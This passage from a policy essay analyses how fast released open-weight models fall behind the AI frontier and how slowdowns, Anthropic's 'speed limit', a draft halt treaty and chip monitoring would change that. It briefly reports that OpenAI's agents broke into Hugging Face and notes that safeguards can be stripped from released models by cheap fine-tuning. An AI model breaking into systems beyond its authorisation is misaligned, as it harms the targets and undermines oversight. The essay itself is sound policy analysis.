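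Governments will also learn more slowly from experience in biology than in hacking. Hackers attack companies every day, so a few months of incident reports can reveal a change. But suppose somebody attempts a biological attack once every two years on average, and a new open model triples the rate. The chance of seeing no attempt in the first four months would be 61%, compared with 85% if the model had made no difference. Four quiet months would therefore be weak evidence that the release was safe. A government that wants to know whether a release is safe before the weights are public has to rely on laboratory trials and tests of the model.

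## What happens to released models if the frontier slows or stops

In the second half of 2026, several AI industry leaders called for slower progress. They were worried about future models, but a slowdown would also affect models already public. A released model loses relative capability only while other models improve, so a limit on AI development would lengthen its relative half-life.

### Three speeds for the frontier

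Take a model that comes out with 57% of the frontier's task horizon, as in the earlier example. The same formula gives its later share for different speeds of progress at the frontier:

| Frontier's horizon doubles | Share after 12 months | Share after 24 months | Share after 12 months, with upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 5.5 months | 13% | 3% | 27% |
| Every 11 months | 27% | 13% | 57% |
| Never | 57% | 57% | over 100% |

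The last column assumes that people keep improving the released model, so that its own horizon doubles every 11 months. If upgrades double the horizon every U months and the frontier's horizon doubles every D months, then

share after t months = starting share × 2^(t/U − t/D).

The share falls if the frontier improves faster than the released model and rises if it improves more slowly. If the frontier stopped, the upgraded model would catch up after about nine months and then become the frontier itself. Z.ai's work on GLM-5.3 shows that large upgrades are possible, but it covers only two months, and nobody knows how long a developer could keep improving one base model at that rate.

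On Epoch AI's trend of 14 ECI points a year, a model that starts 8 points behind the frontier would be 22 points behind after a year. It would be 15 points behind at half that pace, and still 8 points behind if progress stopped.

A slower frontier would also help attackers who switch to each new release. If open models trail the frontier by 4.4 months, a new one starts at 57% of the frontier when the frontier doubles every 5.5 months, but at 76% when it doubles every 11 months. Defenders with the best closed model would have a smaller advantage unless the slowdown also lengthened the lag.

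### Who has to slow down

The table covers the case where a limit on the frontier binds every developer. If instead the closed developers stop and the open ones continue at the old pace, the open developers reach the stopped frontier after 4.4 months and then push it forward. The original release keeps its 57% share until they catch up, but falls to 22% by the end of the year. Its replacement time does not change, because newer open models keep appearing on the old schedule.

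Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they think the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only two months behind at its release, so the six-month estimate may now be too long.

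However, catching up with a leader is easier than overtaking one. Anthropic argues that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it or past it. If so, developers who rely on distillation would remain slightly behind the frontier even after it stopped, and the original release would keep more of its share than the 22% given above.

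Export controls on chips slow the followers rather than the frontier. Amodei wants to keep these controls while American companies slow down, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills he supports for this purpose: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. If Chinese companies had fewer chips, today's open models would probably take longer to replace, but they would keep falling behind closed models at the same rate.

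### The pacing proposals

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI development done largely by AI systems. Willison (2026) names Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

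Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools requested in the open letter as a way to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that the signatories did not ask for a change of pace now. Their one-sentence request does not mention open weights, and it would affect released models only if governments built the tools and then used them.

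*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made a more definite proposal in September. Amodei wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outside evaluators confirm that it is. First Anthropic would accept evaluators, then companies in democratic countries would coordinate, and finally governments would try to include authoritarian states.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation that includes a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a small version of this limit. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on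 AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Amodei proposes waiting 60 to 90 days for the law, and that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

A rough estimate of the effect on released models assumes that developers train two frontier models in each 5.5-month doubling and that every wait adds its full length to the schedule. Waits of 14 days would stretch the doubling time to about 6.4 months, and a release that started at 57% of the frontier's horizon would have 16% after a year instead of 13%. Waits of 90 days would stretch it to about 11.4 months and leave the release with 28%, close to the middle row of the table. The true effect would probably be smaller because researchers can keep working with older models during a wait.

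These figures also depend on every leading developer waiting. While only Anthropic waits, its rivals can move the frontier at their own speed. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the voluntary wait is far too short in any case. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he imagines six more generations of Claude once AI systems start to improve themselves rapidly. With a 14-day wait for each generation, the total wait would be 84 days.

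A waiting period applies to a developer's next model and does not affect models that people have already downloaded. The pre-release tests that Amodei called for in July could delay or block later open models, in which case the models already out would take longer to replace.

In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) proposes a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. He thinks this would slow frontier development more than Amodei's plan. Presumably companies would invest less if competitors could sell the same model the next day.

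Under Gold's law, the best public model would be an open one, so a release could start at 100% of the public frontier instead of 57%. If the law also lengthened the doubling time to 11 months, the release would still be at 47% of the frontier after a year. Defenders would lose the months in which a capability is available only through a company's own service. Companies could still keep internal models private and give governments access to them, but only people whom the company or the government chose to inform could prepare.

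### A draft treaty to halt development

Scher and colleagues want to stop the frontier altogether. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and fear that superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require inspectors to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. They think the halt might need to last decades, and accept that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

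The draft lets people keep using existing open models. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models using more than 10^24 operations each. Since the weights of many of these models would be public, Scher and colleagues write that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them". They think governments can still prevent large modifications. The draft therefore treats any further training of an older model as post-training and limits each run to 10^23 operations.

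This limit would probably have blocked the two upgrades described earlier. GLM-5.3 took about 4 × 10^23 operations by the rough estimate above. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3 × 10^24, so turning it into R1 probably took about 1.7 × 10^23.

People could still easily make small changes to released models, such as stripping out their safeguards or adapting them to a narrow task. Fine-tuning a model the size of GLM-5 on ten million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^18 operations, roughly 1/4,000 of the level at which inspectors become involved.

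Scher and colleagues also want the treaty's technical staff to watch for new prompting methods that make old models perform much better. Such a method could raise a released model above 57% of the frontier even under a strict halt, though it might help closed models just as much.

New open models would be unlikely to replace the old ones. The treaty's limit of 10^24 training operations is about a sixth of what Epoch estimates Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. Without better algorithms, models trained within the limit would probably be worse than those already public. The last open models released before the treaty could remain the best for as long as it lasted.

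The training limits would not by themselves stop a company from publishing a closed model it had already finished, or a thief from stealing one. A leaked frontier model now loses half its relative capability in five or six months. During a halt it would lose none, so companies and governments would have more reason to protect the weights of their best closed models.

Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run. If such a model already exists, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would mean more intrusive monitoring. In 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much.

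That judgement is out of date for the leading closed models. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build newer AI. Open models are only months behind, so a treaty that began now might have to deal with people using downloaded models to do the banned research.

### What control over chips still achieves

Governments cannot recall released weights, but they can track the chips needed to run them. The draft treaty would require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, ten weeks for 10^23 and two years for 10^24. Someone below the monitoring limit could therefore modestly upgrade a released model in secret but could hardly train a large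 new one.

The biggest open models can be too large for the memory of a cluster this size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even when each is stored in half a byte, while sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of fast memory. But the draft measures a cluster by its operations per second, not its memory. Nvidia's H200 is about as fast as the H100 and has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so 16 of them could hold Kimi K3 without exceeding the limit. A user who doesn't mind waiting can also load parts of a model from disk, as some people do with GLM-5.2.

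Chip controls are better at limiting how many copies of a model people run, and how fast, than at stopping anyone from running one. A gang that wants to attack thousands of companies at once needs a lot of hardware, as does a government that wants AI systems to do its research, and inspectors or cloud companies have some chance of noticing that. But someone who wants advice on a laboratory problem needs only one copy and can wait overnight for the answer.

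The amount of hardware needed for a given level of capability also falls quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a Qwen3 model with about 30 billion parameters, which Alibaba released that July, scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, compared with 52 for OpenAI's o1, one of the best models of December 2024. Epoch warned that small models might lag further behind the frontier in practical use, because developers are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

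Figures from 2026 suggest a similar lag. jhammant's *The LLM Time Machine* lists Qwen 3.6 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from April 2026. It takes up 14 gigabytes and scores 88% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The highest score in Epoch's 2025 data was 87%, by xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. That makes the lag about nine months, although this is only one test and the two scores come from different sources.

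Ahmad Osman forecasts that a model running on one gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory will match GLM-5.2 in late 2027, about 18 months after GLM-5.2's release (AI Engineer, 2026). He calls the estimate conservative.

These gains come from new, smaller models. Existing models can be compressed, but not by nearly as much. Even at half a byte per parameter, GLM-5.2 takes up about 377 gigabytes, nearly 12 times the memory of Osman's card. Qwen 3.6 27B does far better on the science questions than a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from September 2024, which scored 49%, so someone with a gaming card gets a better result by downloading the new model.

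A halt would keep capabilities on expensive machines only if it also covered small models. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on 28.5 trillion tokens, the same number used to train GLM-5, takes about 4.6 × 10^24 operations. The draft treaty would forbid such a training run, but a limit at the EU's threshold of 10^25 would not. If governments restricted only the largest training runs, the frontier might slow while Kimi K3's level of ability kept spreading to cheaper computers.

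Research on algorithms would also have to stop. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with frontier models falls five- to tenfold each year, and that better algorithms alone cut it about threefold. Scher and colleagues use a similar figure for training. At that rate, inspectors who began by monitoring clusters of 16 H100s would have to monitor single chips within three years and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

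### More time for defenders

A halt would keep old releases close to the frontier, but it would give defenders more time to make them harmless. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment.

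The hospital in the earlier example needs 24 months to replace its scanners. Two years into a complete halt, a model released just before the halt would still have 57% of the frontier's horizon, and its relative half-life would be infinite. But the hospital would have new scanners by then, and the attacks that worked on the old ones would no longer give anyone access, so the model's danger period for that target would be over. Without a halt, the model's share would have fallen to 3%, but attackers would have had two years of stronger open models to use against the new scanners.

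The gain is larger for capabilities that only closed models have. A halt that binds everyone keeps such a capability from reaching open models, so defenders get the full length of the halt as extra time to prepare. The table starts from the 4.7 months that defenders had before GLM-5.3 and rests on three assumptions: defenders begin work at once, nobody leaks a closed model, and open developers resume at their old pace when the halt ends.

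| Target | Danger period without a halt | With a one-year halt | With a two-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital scanners that need replacing | 19 months | 7 months | none |
| General protection against pandemics | 55 months | 43 months | 31 months |

If only the closed developers paused, none of these figures would improve, because open developers would reach the capability on the old schedule.

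A halt would also stop defenders' tools from improving. This might matter little at first in software security, since AI already finds flaws much faster than people can repair them. The loss could be greater in medicine, where Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Better models might also shorten the five years assumed for protection against pandemics. The draft treaty would preserve some of these benefits by allowing AI research on specific applications such as drug discovery, but not those that depend on more capable general models.

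Scher and colleagues do not think better defences can replace a halt, because they expect some attacks, possibly biological ones, to be cheap to carry out and infeasible to defend against. If an open model can already help with such an attack before a halt begins, the extra time the halt gives defenders will not help them stop it.
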